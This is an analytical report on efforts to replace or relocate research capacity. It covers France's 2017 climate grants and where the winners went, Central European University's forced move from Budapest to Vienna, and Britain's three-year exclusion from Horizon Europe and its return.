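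Some of the substitutes from Trump's first term were still useful in his second. In January 2025, Bloomberg again offered to cover the American share of the UN climate secretariat's budget. A year later, Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the UN climate treaty itself, which no donor could prevent. The Climate Alliance still had about two dozen members, and Carbon Mapper's satellite was by then in orbit to detect methane.

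The National Climate Assessment was harder to replace in 2025 than it had been in 2017. That April, the administration dismissed the nearly 400 scientists who were working on the next edition. The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society then invited researchers to submit papers to a joint collection, but said it would not replace the assessment. Although the societies could review and publish the science, they had no substitute for the federal staff who had coordinated the assessment and could not make agencies take part.

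## From 2017: France's climate grants and where their holders went

On June 1, 2017, hours after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, French President Emmanuel Macron invited American climate researchers to work in France. He named the effort "Make Our Planet Great Again", after Trump's slogan. When Macron met the first grant winners that December, he said France would "be there to replace" American climate funding, according to Daily Sabah's *France names winners of climate research grants* (2017).

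France could not have replaced much of it, since the state spent only €25.3 million in total on the program's main grants. But the program is worth studying because a French agency later recorded where the grant winners went, while most rescue programs have only counted placements.

### How the grants worked

The main grants lasted three to five years and were worth up to €1.5 million, as Offord reported in *France Announces Winners of "Make Our Planet Great Again" Grants*. The state paid €500,000 to €750,000 of this, depending on the scientist's experience, and the host institution had to at least match that. CNRS News' *Make our Planet Great Again* explains that hosts could pay partly in kind, for example with access to instruments.

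Applicants had to have lived outside France for at least two years. They did not have to be American, to have worked in the United States, or to have lost anything because of Trump.

The CNRS, France's national center for scientific research, first screened applicants' CVs. Those who passed wrote a proposal with the French laboratory they hoped to join. The French National Research Agency (ANR) sent the proposals to outside reviewers and then to an international jury led by Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia. ANR's *Appel à projets Make Our Planet Great Again* (2018) describes the second round, in which the jury graded 38 proposals A+, A or B and funded the 14 that got an A+. The jury considered the quality of the research, its likely impact, the scientist, the host laboratory and the host's contribution. Danger to the applicant's work at home was not a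 criterion, so the program was more about recruitment than rescue.

Germany joined in July 2017 with similar rules and €15 million for 13 projects. *Multidisciplinary science funding is more than ever a planetary priority* (Richards, Ervens and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both countries. In France, 340 people applied, 122 passed the first stage and 40 (12%) won grants. In Germany, 287 applied, 62 passed the first stage and 13 (5%) won grants.

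Other sources give different totals for France. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research announced 18 winners in December 2017, 14 more in 2018 and 12 more in March 2019, which makes 44, but its last announcement, *Make Our Planet Great Again*, put the total at 42. CNRS News counted 43 later that year, and ANR counts 41 funded projects. The most likely explanation is that a few winners withdrew or left early. Three people on the ministry's lists, Joost de Gouw, Carlo Jaeger and Vincent Savolainen, did not sign the 2026 essay by Richards and colleagues. If they were the ones who left, that would account for the difference between 43 and 40, but this is a guess, since they may simply not have wanted to sign. ANR managed the state's money, so 41 is the best number for working out costs.

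### Who came, and why

*Shaping Transatlantic Climate Research Collaboration*, a booklet by the Embassy of France in the United States, reports that 21 of the 43 winners came from the United States. CNRS News lists 12 winners from the US and 12 from France, "mostly working in the US". These figures must count nationalities, because nobody living in France could apply. So at most 12 of the 21 were American, and at least nine were foreigners working in the US. If "mostly" means more than half, at least seven of the 21 were French scientists returning home.

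Other Europeans used the program to return to Europe, though not to their own country. One was Benjamin Sanderson, who is British, according to AP, and came from a research center in Colorado. In the German program, seven of the 13 winners had been living and working in the United States.

It is harder to say how many moved because of politics. Harvey (2020) interviewed three of the winners for *What now for scientists who fled U.S. because of Trump?*, and each had more than one reason for moving. Philip Schulz, a German who worked on solar cells, was finishing a temporary job at a federal laboratory in Colorado and needed another. Trump's election made him worry about his field's prospects in America and helped him decide to leave. Thomas Lauvaux had spent ten years in the United States, most recently at Pennsylvania State University, studying carbon emissions from cities. He found it hard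 to work without knowing whether datasets and colleagues would still be there, but he was also returning to his home country.

Camille Parmesan, an American ecologist, had moved to the University of Plymouth in England before the election, though the ministry listed her under the University of Texas at Austin, where she still had an affiliation. Brexit made her think about leaving England, and Trump's victory put her off going back to America. By recruiting her from England, France kept her from returning to the United States.

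Two others gave different reasons. Carol Lee, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin who had worked with the University of Montpellier, told VOA that American scientists were being ignored (*In France, American Scientists Are Trying to 'Make Planet Great Again'*). James Clark, an ecologist at Duke University, complained of a shortage of research money that had lasted "for decades", according to Scientific American (*French Program That Lampoons Trump's Catchphrase Draws U.S. Scientists*).

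Five interviews may not represent all the winners, and reporters writing about Trump probably looked for scientists with something to say about him. The head of a French laboratory that hosted several winners told CNRS News that the program's relevance and the quality of the laboratories had persuaded people to come, and that some had seized the chance to work in France again. Politics seems to have influenced many of the winners, but I would not assume it was decisive for most of them.

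### Where they went afterwards

ANR's *L'Accord de Paris sur le climat* (2025) accounts for all 41 winners in France.

| Outcome | Winners |
|---|---|
| Hired by a French research body or university | 19 |
| Started a business in France | 2 |
| Left France, but stayed in the European Research Area | 6 |
| Left France for somewhere else, other than the US | 4 |
| Returned to the United States | 7 |
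| Retired | 2 |
| Died | 1 |

About half stayed in France, but ANR's figures on nationality suggest that the French winners were much more likely to stay than the foreign ones. Of the 21 who stayed, three were American, two Canadian, two German, and one each Peruvian, Spanish and Japanese. The other 11 were presumably French. Since only 12 of the original winners were French, almost all of the French scientists the program brought home stayed, compared with about a third of the foreigners.

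The seven who returned to the United States had all held university posts there before they won, and six of them were senior, so they had jobs to go back to. Schulz did not, because his contract was running out. By December 2020 he had a permanent post at the CNRS, as did Parmesan, who expected to stay until she retired. Lauvaux was still undecided and thought Joe Biden's election might create opportunities in America.

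ANR says the winners who left still work with their French hosts, so France kept some of the collaborations. But the seven who went back to the United States had spent three to five years abroad, long enough to cover the first Trump administration, and were presumably home again when the much larger cuts began in 2025.

ANR does not name the people in each group, and its count leaves out the German program. The affiliations in the 2026 essay give some of the missing information. Sanderson lists only a research center in Oslo. Ludmila Cojocaru, who had held a grant in Bordeaux, lists only the University of Tokyo, and Yutsung Tsai, one of the Americans recruited to Germany, lists only the University of Wyoming. Clark and Lee list both their old American universities and their French laboratories, and Christina Richards, the essay's first author, lists both Florida and Tübingen. These double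 affiliations don't show where anyone lives, because scientists often list the place where they did the work as well as their current employer.

### What the winners say about the program

Richards and colleagues report that the 53 winners in the two countries produced 946 publications and other products. Other scientific papers had cited these more than 23,000 times, and policy documents nearly 1,600 times. They also write that all but one of the winners were hired into permanent academic posts during the program, although the grants came with no promise of one.

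The essay is mostly by grant winners and members of their research groups, along with Stéphane Blanc, who coordinated the program for the CNRS. They know the program well but have an interest in its reputation, and they argue for more programs like it.

The claim about permanent posts doesn't specify where they were, so a professor who went home to an American university could count, as could Sanderson in Oslo. The claim also doesn't fit easily with ANR's figures, in which two winners started businesses and seven returned to a country where they had already held university posts. Perhaps the founders took academic jobs first, or the essay counts posts that people held before they came to France.

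A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. The juries picked people with excellent records, who would probably have published a lot wherever they worked. A better study would compare the winners with the 82 applicants in France who passed the first stage but did not win, especially those who came closest, much as Ganguli did for the Soros grants. With so few people, it could detect only a large effect, but it would still be more informative than counting the winners' papers.

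### What each scientist cost

Each winner cost the French treasury €25.3 million divided by the number of winners. The hosts had to match the state's money, so the full cost was at least twice as high, although part of the hosts' share was equipment and laboratory space they already had.

| | State money only | With the hosts' share |
|---|---|---|
| Per winner (41) | €617,000 | €1.2 million |
| Per winner who stayed in France (21) | €1.2 million | €2.4 million |
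| Per foreigner who stayed in France (about 10) | €2.5 million | €5.1 million |

The lower rows understate what the program achieved if its purpose was research rather than immigration. The grants paid for whole research groups, including 267 years of work by postdoctoral researchers, and the French projects had produced 618 journal articles by the end of 2024. The people who left had first worked in France for several years.

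Germany's €15 million comes to about €1.15 million for each of its 13 projects. The French state's share of a single grant would pay for more than ten two-year fellowships from the Scholar Rescue Fund, though each fellowship supports only one person. France was paying much more to attract people who mostly had other choices.

### The objection from French scientists

Many French researchers thought the money should have gone to them. The union SNCS-FSU called the grants "an insult to French scientists" and said the program brought no additional support for French research, according to Science|Business' *Trump defying grants lure 18 climate scientists France*. In September 2017 Damien Adam, a member of parliament from Macron's own party, passed on similar worries and asked the government to reassure researchers about their funding.

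The government took 20 months to reply. It said, in the Assemblée nationale's *Candidature des chercheurs étrangers dans le domaine climatique*, that it had given French laboratories an extra €25 million and had increased the research budget for 2018. The extra money almost exactly matched what the state spent on the grants, so the government could fairly say that it had not simply taken the grant money from French laboratories.

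The union still had a point, because French institutions covered the hosts' half of the cost and could have spent at least the cash on something else. Blanc himself told VOA that France did not invest enough in research, though he expected a coming law to help. But the claim that French research got nothing was exaggerated, because the grants paid for young researchers in French laboratories, about a third of whom had not been working abroad beforehand.

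### The recruitment programs of 2025 and 2026

European institutions tried again when Trump's second administration began cutting science. Aix-Marseille University announced its own program, Safe Place for Science, in March 2025. It planned to spend €15 million on about 15 researchers over three years, or roughly €1 million each, close to the full cost of a 2017 grant. Nearly 300 people had applied by mid-April.

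The French government followed with a national program, Choose France for Science. The Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Profil des 33 premiers lauréats* (2025) reports that by November 24, 2025, people had opened more than 2,000 application files but submitted only 104, and the jury had chosen 33. Opening a file takes a few minutes, so the 104 submissions are a better measure of how many scientists were seriously thinking of moving.

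Of those 33 winners, 29 came from American institutions, including Harvard, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. Only 15 were American citizens, and eight were French. Americans made up 45% of the winners, compared with 28% in 2017, and the French 24%, compared with 28%. Health research was the largest field, with 37% of the winners, whereas the earlier program covered only climate, the environment and energy. Aix-Marseille is also a host institution for the national program, so adding the two programs' winners together could count some people twice.

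The European Union's Choose Europe, announced in May 2025 with €500 million for 2025–2027, is harder to assess. It works largely through existing grants open to scientists from many countries, so there is no single list of its recruits from America. In November 2026 the European Commission added €210 million to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships (Euronews, *La Commission européenne ajoute 210 millions d'euros aux bourses Marie Skłodowska-Curie*, 2026). Winning one of these fellowships made little difference to publications among applicants near the cutoff, so the extra money may do more for recruitment than for research output.

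France still uses the name Make Our Planet Great Again, but now for a smaller kind of grant. Campus France's *125 new MOPGA 2025 laureates are coming to France* (2025) describes one-year fellowships for young researchers from 42 countries. A year is long enough to learn a method or start a collaboration, but too short to resettle a researcher.

There is still no good count of how many scientists the newer programs have moved from the United States, and some award winners may never make the move. Even for the 2017 program, ANR published its tally only in December 2025. If the new French winners behave like the earlier ones, nearly all of the eight French citizens will stay, along with about a third of the other 25, which would give France around 16 lasting recruits from its first 33 awards. The number could well be higher, because American universities and agencies are in worse shape than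 they were when the first group was deciding whether to go home.

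## 2017–2020: Central European University's move from Budapest to Vienna

Central European University (CEU) moved most of its teaching, and the people who did it, from Budapest to Vienna, whereas France's climate grants moved scientists one at a time. CEU left because a Hungarian law of April 2017 stopped it from admitting students to its American degree programs.

### An American university in Hungary

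George Soros, who later paid for the emergency grants to Soviet scientists, founded CEU in 1991 to teach the social sciences and humanities in formerly communist countries. It held its first classes in Prague, with about 100 students. In 1993 it started moving to Budapest after a conflict between Soros and the Czech government.

Legally, CEU in Budapest became two universities on one campus. One was American, chartered by the State of New York but with no teaching there. The other was Hungarian and used the university's Hungarian name, Közép-európai Egyetem. Hungary accredited it in 2004 after a joint declaration with New York State, according to Scholars at Risk (2017). Students could then earn degrees from both countries, but most programs remained solely American. Zsolt Enyedi, one of CEU's leaders, told Science|Business in December 2018 that only a fifth of the programs had Hungarian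 accreditation.

### The law of April 2017

The Hungarian parliament passed the law on April 4, a week after a minister introduced it. The law required all foreign universities to teach in their home country as well, and those from outside the European Union also needed an agreement between Hungary and their home country. CEU met neither condition. It could start teaching in New York, but an agreement required the Hungarian government's signature, which gave the government a veto.

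People soon called the law "Lex CEU", although it did not name the university. About 70,000 people protested in Budapest before the president signed it, according to WENR, an education newsletter.

Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said that CEU was cheating by awarding American degrees without operating in America, and that this gave it an unfair advantage over other universities. Hungary later argued in court that it was preventing deceptive practices and protecting public order (*European Commission v. Hungary*, 2025). CEU replied that no law had required it to teach in the United States and that the government was singling it out. Hungary's ombudsman for educational rights agreed that the law discriminated against CEU, and said he had received no complaint about the university's legal status in 17 years.

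Orbán was describing a real oddity, but Hungary had accepted it since 2004. The government's later behavior also counts against his explanation. CEU set up activities in New York State with Bard College, and in 2018 it said it was in "full compliance" with the rule on teaching in its home country, according to Daily News Hungary's *CEU signals intent to remain in Budapest*. The government still would not sign the agreement it had negotiated with New York State in 2017. The American ambassador, David Cornstein, tried and failed to arrange a deal, and concluded that the dispute was between Orbán and Soros and had nothing to do with academic freedom. He was probably right about the motive, but closing a university's programs because of who founded it still restricts academic freedom.

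### Nine months to open in another country

In March 2018, before it decided to leave Budapest, CEU was planning an additional site in Vienna, and Vienna's mayor welcomed the idea, as ANSA's *Austria* (2018) reported. A Czech minister had already offered buildings in Prague.

On October 25, 2018, CEU said it would enroll new students in Vienna unless the government guaranteed its academic freedom by December 1. The government called this "a political ploy", according to the Associated Press' *Soros-backed university in Hungary partly moving to Vienna*. On December 3, CEU announced that it was moving. The Budapest Business Journal reported that CEU could not wait longer because the law barred it from accepting new students after January 1, 2019, and it needed time to recruit for September.

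In December 2018, nine months before classes were due to start in Vienna, CEU was still negotiating for a temporary building there, according to Vindobona's *Soros University Leaves Budapest in Favor of Vienna* (2018). It started teaching on time in September 2019, and Soros opened the main campus on November 15. In the first year, new students studied in both cities, older students finished their degrees in Budapest, and staff commuted between the two by train, a journey of under three hours. From September 2020, everyone studying for an American degree was to be in Vienna, along with their teachers, according to Times Higher Education.

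CEU obtained Austrian accreditation as a private university and kept its American accreditation throughout. A student who started a master's degree in Budapest could therefore get the same American degree as one who started in Vienna a year later.

Finding a permanent home was much harder. CEU planned to move by 2023 to the Otto Wagner Areal, a historic hospital site. It gave up that plan in June 2022 because the changes it needed would have damaged the architecture, according to a joint statement (Central European University and City of Vienna, 2022). It then chose a site near the main railway station and hoped to move there by the end of 2028 (Eder, 2024, *Soros-Backed University Ends Hungary Era With New Vienna Campus*). By November 2024 it had abandoned that plan too.

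### Who paid

Soros began funding CEU's independence long before the crisis. In 2001 he gave it a $250 million endowment, which he called "a cutting of the umbilical cord", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In 2005 he added €170 million, which brought the endowment to €400 million. It now stands at €554 million. Spending 4% of that each year would give CEU about €22 million, or €15,500 per student, without relying on any government.

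When the Vienna campus opened, Soros announced that his foundation would commit €750 million to the university, according to the Associated Press (2019). Reports differ on how much of this was new. Times Higher Education called all of it additional, while Research Professional News' *Funding boosted as Hungarian government forces university to move* put the additional money at €550 million. The money was meant to support CEU for years, so neither figure is the cost of the move.

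CEU never became independent of Soros. Yehuda Elkana, its rector in 2001, said potential donors asked why they should give money to George Soros. According to *CEU to maintain its presence in Budapest*, an alumni campaigner's account (CEU Alumni Petitioner, 2024), Soros's Open Society Foundations were still CEU's largest funder in 2024 and had refused to pay for the campus near the station some months before CEU gave up the plan. In November 2024 the foundations promised to keep supporting CEU through 2032 and beyond. Orbán wanted CEU gone because of its connection with Soros, whose money also made the move possible.

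### A court victory that came too late

The European Commission took Hungary to court in December 2017 for allegedly breaking EU law, according to European Sources Online's *CJEU Case C-66/18*. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Hungary on October 6, 2020.

The Court relied partly on trade law. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization treaty, Hungary had promised to treat foreign universities no worse than its own. Requiring an agreement with a university's home country broke that promise, as did requiring the university to teach there. For universities from other European countries, the teaching requirement also broke the EU's rules on setting up and providing services across borders, as publicgoods.eu explains.

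Both conditions also violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects academic freedom, the freedom to found educational institutions and the freedom to conduct a business. The Charter binds a member state only when the state is carrying out EU law, and the EU has little power over universities. The Charter applied here because the Hungarian law affected obligations under the trade treaty, which are part of EU law since the EU is a party to the treaty. Kende and Puskas (2020) note that no European court had previously interpreted the Charter's article on academic freedom as it applies to institutions.

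The ruling came 21 months after the date from which CEU could no longer admit new students. To keep the university in Budapest, the Court would have had to suspend the law before the end of 2018, and by then it had not held a hearing. By the time it ruled, CEU had leases, students and Austrian accreditation in Vienna. Hungary had to amend the law, but CEU's leaders chose not to return, according to Népszava's *Mégis visszatérhet Budapestre a CEU* (2026). The judgment could remove two illegal conditions, but Orbán was still in power and might have found another way to force the university out. CEU's rector, Michael Ignatieff, had already called the move permanent in December 2018, and told The PIE News that CEU would not be a "university in exile".

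The judgment may be more useful to other universities. An EU government that wants to expel one now knows that this method is illegal, but also that the case took almost three years.

### What survived the move

CEU had 1,217 students in 2019 and 1,429 in 2025–26. The growth came from undergraduates, whom it began admitting only in 2020. Without its 253 undergraduates, CEU would have had 1,176 students in 2025–26, about 3% fewer than in 2019. It had 200 faculty members that year and ranked 45th in the world for politics in one 2026 table. Such rankings depend partly on reputation, which changes slowly, but there is no sign of a collapse like that of mathematics at Göttingen after 1933.

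The number of employees who left because of the move is harder to establish. In 2026 doctoral researchers told the Austrian magazine Profil that CEU had wrongly made them register as self-employed and so denied them employees' benefits. The university has also decided to close its nationalism studies program.

CEU kept the Open Society Archives, with about 7,500 meters of documents, in Budapest, along with the Institute for Advanced Study, the new Democracy Institute and the main library. In December 2022, when other Hungarian libraries were closing for the winter, CEU opened its library to students and teachers from all the country's universities, according to D&T's *CEU Expands Access to its Budapest Library* (2022). The library still kept regular hours in 2026. The Budapest staff also started an online program that had taught almost 1,000 Ukrainian students by 2024.

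These units nearly lost their link with the university. CEU let its Hungarian accreditation expire in 2022. In 2024 its trustees decided to close the Hungarian legal entity because the last students on Hungarian degrees were about to graduate, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *CEU Closing Hungarian University Entity*. A strategy paper commissioned by the Open Society Foundations went further and recommended "uncoupling" CEU from Budapest altogether. Alumni objected in a petition, published by Historiografija.hr as *Petition*, that uncoupling would support Orbán's claim that CEU had left by choice. By November 2024 the trustees had dropped the idea. The alumni campaign may have helped, but Donald Trump had just won the American election and the plan for a new Vienna campus had collapsed, so the trustees had other reasons to keep Budapest.

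Hungarian students probably lost the most. In 2019 CEU had about 255 of them, a fifth of its students. Hungarians now have to live in Vienna to earn a CEU degree, and the alumni campaigner wrote in 2024 that rising costs were making this harder for students without money. Hungary also lost research funding. CEU staff had once won two of the three starting grants that the European Research Council awarded to researchers in Hungary, and researchers can take such grants with them when they move.

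### After Orbán's defeat

Orbán lost the election of April 12, 2026, to Péter Magyar, whose party had promised to restore universities' autonomy. The next day CEU's rector, Carsten Schneider, ruled out moving back. "You cannot move a university twice," he said in Times Higher Education's *University exiled by Orbán to remain abroad after election defeat* (2026), although CEU had already moved twice, the first time when it was small and new. He argued more convincingly that Orbán might win again in two years.

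Sixteen days after the election, the Hungarian authorities recognized CEU's Budapest unit as a research site. CEU had applied for this in 2024 so it could bring in researchers from outside Europe on long visas. In June the director of the archives, István Rév, said that CEU would offer degrees in both cities, possibly from the fall. *Megkérdeztük a CEU-t, egyelőre nincs tervben, hogy az egyetem visszatérjen Budapestre* (Nagy, 2026) reports that CEU's Democracy Institute denied this the next day.

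But the question is open again. CEU has begun asking its staff and students in both cities how to develop its work there, and it has not decided whether to restart degrees in Budapest (Molnár, *Visszatérésre készülhet a CEU, már zajlanak a belső egyeztetések*, December 3, 2026). The election has made a second campus in Budapest possible, but a full return still looks unlikely. Teaching in both cities would cost more, but it would give CEU somewhere to go if either government turned against it. The alumni campaigner was already worried about the far right in Austria.

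### What other institutions could copy

Few universities have a billionaire founder, but a smaller reserve could pay for the most dangerous period, when an institution has to run two sites at once. An institution that normally spends €30 million a year would need €15 million to cover a 25% rise in costs for two years. It would have to keep the money where the hostile government could not freeze it.

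A second accreditation is easier to copy, but an institution has to get it years in advance, and it protects less than it seems to. CEU's American charter kept its degrees valid, but Hungary could still stop it from teaching for them in Budapest, and the new law targeted that foreign charter. CEU's Hungarian accreditation covered too few programs to replace the American one. An institution that wants to survive losing either accreditation should get both for all its main programs.

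Contacting Vienna early was the easiest precaution. CEU was discussing a site there nine months before it announced the move in December 2018. If it had waited until then to start, it might well not have been ready for the next academic year. Any institution can make a provisional agreement with a city or a partner university abroad. Having a suitable city nearby is partly luck, although commuting mattered mainly in the first year.

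The kind of university CEU was also made it easier to move. A historian or an economist can start work in a rented office, while a biologist might have to leave behind animals or specimens that took years to produce. Four-fifths of CEU's students were foreigners, who had already chosen to move abroad for their degrees. A university that mainly teaches local people could keep its name and staff by moving, but would lose most of its students.

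## 2016–2024: British science outside Horizon Europe and its return

British universities kept their staff, their buildings and their right to award degrees when Britain left the European Union. But for three years they lost their place in Horizon Europe, the EU's research program for 2021–2027, because of a dispute over goods crossing the Irish Sea. The British government replaced most of the lost funding, so those years are a fair test of how well money can substitute for membership in the program.

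### What the programs offered besides money

Horizon Europe, worth over £80 billion, replaced a similar program, Horizon 2020. Its first part, Pillar 1, mostly supports individual scientists. The best-known grants come from the European Research Council (ERC), which usually gives €1.5 million to €2.5 million over five years for research on any subject. Universities compete to employ the winners. Pillar 2 pays for consortia, in which universities, institutes and companies from several countries work together on problems such as disease or clean energy. One member coordinates each project and deals with the EU. Pillar 3 helps new companies.

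A consortium can outlast any single grant. A project coordinated by Imperial College London, with 29 research partners and a €23.8 million award, developed a blood test to find the cause of an illness in under two hours. According to Universities UK's *Realising our potential* (2026), the collaboration had grown through almost 20 years of successive EU programs. A British funder could have paid for Imperial's part of the work, but it could hardly have arranged funding for all the other partners at the same time.

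### Losing ground before the exclusion

Britain kept its full rights in Horizon 2020 until the program ended in 2020, but it lost much of its position after the referendum of June 2016. The shares in this table come from the UK government's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes, 2014-2024*, and each year is the year of the funding call.

| Britain's share of | Peak | Low | 2024 |
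|---|---|---|---|
| All funding | 16.0% (2015) | 5.8% (2023) | 9.3% |
| ERC funding | 21.9% (2015) | 12.1% (2023) | 14.4% |
| Pillar 2 funding | 13.4% (2015) | 3.7% (2023) | 6.2% |
| Pillar 2 coordinators | 12.4% (2015) | 2.7% (2020) | 5.6% |

Britain's share of coordinators fell by more than three quarters while British universities were still eligible to coordinate. Much of the decline seems to have happened because British researchers applied less often. Britain submitted more proposals than any other country in 2014 but was only fifth in 2020, according to Chemistry World's *Brexit led to decline in UK participation in EU research programmes*. The success rate of proposals with British members did not change, so reviewers were probably not marking them down. However, that rate leaves out consortia that decided against having a British partner, and researchers complained that joining consortia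 had become difficult.

The referendum cannot explain the whole decline in Britain's share of Pillar 1 funding. That share peaked in 2014, two years before the vote, and any country's share falls when others improve. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much Britain's share would have fallen if there had been no referendum.

### Why association took three years

A country that joins through association pays a contribution based mainly on the size of its economy. Its researchers can coordinate projects, but it gets no vote on the program's rules. It also can't negotiate until the EU has formally adopted each seven-year program, so it may miss the start.

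Britain and the EU agreed in principle on association in their trade deal of December 24, 2020, and expected to complete the formalities within months. But they were soon in dispute over Northern Ireland. To avoid a hard border on the island of Ireland, Britain had accepted checks on goods arriving in Northern Ireland from the rest of the United Kingdom. It then postponed some of the checks and demanded changes to the arrangement, and in 2022 the government introduced a bill to override parts of it.

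The European Commission would not complete Britain's association with Horizon Europe while the dispute over Northern Ireland continued. Britain argued that the delay broke the trade deal and asked for formal consultations in August 2022, but these did not end the delay. In February 2023 Britain and the EU settled the dispute with a new agreement, the Windsor Framework, and the Commission said work on association could begin. The two sides took another six months to agree on how much Britain would pay.

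### Move abroad or lose the grant

Researchers in Britain could still apply for ERC grants in 2021 because Britain was expected to join Horizon Europe. But only an institution in the EU or an associated country could hold a grant. Britain had still not joined in 2022, so the ERC told the winners there that they would lose their grants unless they moved to an eligible country.

Reported counts differ slightly, but about 150 researchers in Britain won European Research Council (ERC) grants in the first competitions. By the summer of 2022 about 20 of them, roughly one in eight, had chosen to move abroad, and the ERC had begun canceling about 115 of the grants. Those who stayed could get the same amount from the British government, and without that offer more would probably have left. Even 20 departures mattered, because an international jury had chosen these scientists as among the best in Europe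 and foreign universities wanted them.

### The guarantee

The government announced its Horizon Europe guarantee in November 2021. British researchers applied to the EU as before, and the EU's reviewers judged their proposals. If a proposal succeeded, UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, paid the British share of the project. British teams could therefore work in consortia with partners who received EU money. By the summer of 2023 the agency had offered more than £1 billion. With few exceptions, British organizations received no EU money for these years, according to UK Parliament's *Horizon Europe* (2024).

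The UK's funding guarantee was quicker and cheaper to run than most substitutes for lost funding, because the government did not have to recruit reviewers or set up a competition. Researchers knew they would receive the full sum if they won. The guarantee worked well for people who needed only a salary, a laboratory and a few assistants.

The funding guarantee worked less well for consortia, because British teams could not coordinate Pillar 2 projects. The government extended the guarantee repeatedly instead of promising at the start to cover the whole program, so someone in Madrid putting together a team for a deadline ten months away could not be sure that a British partner would have funding. Universities UK quotes a university whose established European partners had left it out of applications because of the uncertainty. Universities UK's members gave uncertainty as the main reason for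 taking part less, even though the money was still available.

Britain's share of funding for digital technology, industry and space, which is part of Pillar 2, fell from 11.9% in 2015 to 1.7% in 2023. Too few British teams were still applying, though those that did apply did well. In 2022, 19.6% of all proposals with a British member succeeded, the highest rate in the eleven years of official figures.

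### Pioneer, the plan to go it alone

In April 2023, before the talks had finished, the government published a plan for a domestic replacement called Pioneer. It would have cost about £14.6 billion up to 2027–28, roughly what Britain had expected to pay for Horizon Europe. The plan included fellowships for leading researchers, support for business innovation, research facilities, and global collaboration.

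Pioneer's supporters had a reasonable argument. Britain could choose its own priorities, offer longer fellowships than the ERC, and work with the United States or Japan as easily as with Germany. Every pound would go to research that Britain had chosen, whereas a country associated to Horizon Europe may pay in more than its researchers win. Pioneer also would not depend on good relations with the EU.

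Pioneer, the proposed British alternative to Horizon Europe, would have depended on the Treasury. Earlier in 2023, the government had taken back £1.6 billion set aside for association but not spent, so scientists had reason to doubt that it would protect Pioneer's budget for years. Pioneer would also have had to build its reputation from nothing. Universities in any country know that the holder of an ERC grant beat competitors from all over Europe, and a new British fellowship could not have offered that recognition at first.

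In a Universities UK survey in spring 2026, 89% of the members who responded disagreed that a long-term commitment to an equivalent British scheme would be preferable to Horizon Europe. Because the alternative offered both equivalent funding and a long-term commitment, this is decent evidence that they valued something in Horizon Europe besides money and certainty. However, they were not neutral judges of value for money, since universities receive the grants without paying the contribution, and they answered when the return was going well.

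Britain did choose the domestic option for nuclear fusion. It stayed out of Euratom, the EU's separate nuclear research program, and planned to spend up to £650 million on its own fusion program.

### Papers and people

Joint papers declined much less than joint grants. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) reports that researchers in nine older EU member states published with colleagues in Britain at a very stable rate between 2018 and 2024. Papers with authors from only Britain and one of these states became slightly less common, while papers with authors from more countries became slightly more common.

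*Gender Differences in International Research Collaboration in European Union* (2025) finds that England's joint publications with EU countries fell in 2020 and 2022, and attributes the decline to Brexit and reduced participation in EU projects. But the pandemic also disrupted research in those years, and England kept its position relative to other countries.

Neither study compares Britain with a similar country that stayed in the EU, so neither can isolate the effect of Brexit. Papers also lag behind funding, since a Horizon 2020 project that began in 2020 could run until 2025. The figures may have stayed stable because the loss of projects has yet to show up in publications, or because researchers who already knew each other kept working together, partly with British money. Both explanations are probably partly true.

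*Homecoming After Brexit* (Sanliturk and colleagues, 2022) used the addresses on scientific papers to trace researchers' moves into and out of Britain before and after the referendum. After the vote, researchers who had begun publishing in the EU became more likely to leave Britain, while those who had begun in Britain became more likely to return from the EU. A count of all researchers in Britain would miss much of this, because the two movements partly cancel out. The study covers only the first few years after the vote, before the exclusion from Horizon Europe, so it measures a reaction to Brexit in general. The ecologist who left Plymouth for France in those years, partly because of Brexit, would be one example of that reaction.

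### The price of coming back

Britain and the EU announced a deal on September 7, 2023, and Britain became an associated country in Horizon Europe on January 1, 2024. It agreed to pay an average of about €2.43 billion a year for Horizon Europe and about €154 million a year for Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation program. It paid nothing for 2021–2023. To guard against a slow recovery, British negotiators also obtained an automatic correction that compensates Britain if its contribution exceeds what its researchers win by more than 16%.

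British organizations won €994 million from the 2024 calls, about 40% of the average yearly contribution. The comparison is rough because official statistics omit several kinds of grant, including some the EU pays through intermediaries. But the gap is so much larger than 16% that the correction was probably worth a lot to Britain. Whether the rest of the cost was worthwhile depends on the value of the partnerships, which nobody has measured well.

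Association also gives Britain slightly less access than full membership would. The EU kept Britain out of 18 of the 1,163 topics in its 2023 and 2024 calls, and British companies cannot get investment from the European Innovation Council's fund.

### How much has returned

Britain's share of funding in 2024 was 9.3%, according to official figures, close to its level in the last years of Horizon 2020 but well below the 16.0% of 2015. The increase since 2023 is slightly less certain than it looks. For 2021–2023, the government had to count the sums successful applicants had requested, while for 2024 it counted grants that were signed or in preparation. Some successful proposals never become grants, and others change in value before signing. Universities UK also reports a bigger increase in Pillar 1, from 8% to 14%, than the government's 11.0% to 14.3%.

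Individual researchers recovered fastest. In the 2024 competitions, Britain won more of the ERC's grants for established scientists than any other country. In 2025 it came first in the ERC's mid-career grants and in Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships. Science|Business' *After returning to the EU research programme in 2024* (2025) reported that by May 2025, British researchers had secured €283 million, or 11.3%, of the money awarded that year. Only Germany had more. The full-year share could be quite different, since these figures cover just five months.

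British participation in consortia has recovered more slowly. Wonkhe notes that many 2024 deadlines still belonged to the 2023 calls, so British applicants were covered by the guarantee and could not coordinate projects. The September 2023 deal also left some applicants to the new calls with little or no time to find partners before deadlines in early 2024. In July 2025 the Russell Group, which represents large research universities, put British performance in collaborative projects at 60–70% of its past level, according to Science|Business' *UK at 60-70% of past performance in Horizon collaborations, says Russell Group*.

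Britain has regained only some of its coordinator roles. It had 5.6% of Pillar 2 coordinators in 2024, twice its share in 2020 but less than half its share in 2015. An individual can apply for an ERC grant as soon as the rules allow, but a coordinator has to persuade perhaps a dozen organizations to depend on a British university for several years, and some of them had recently been advised, or had decided themselves, to avoid doing so.

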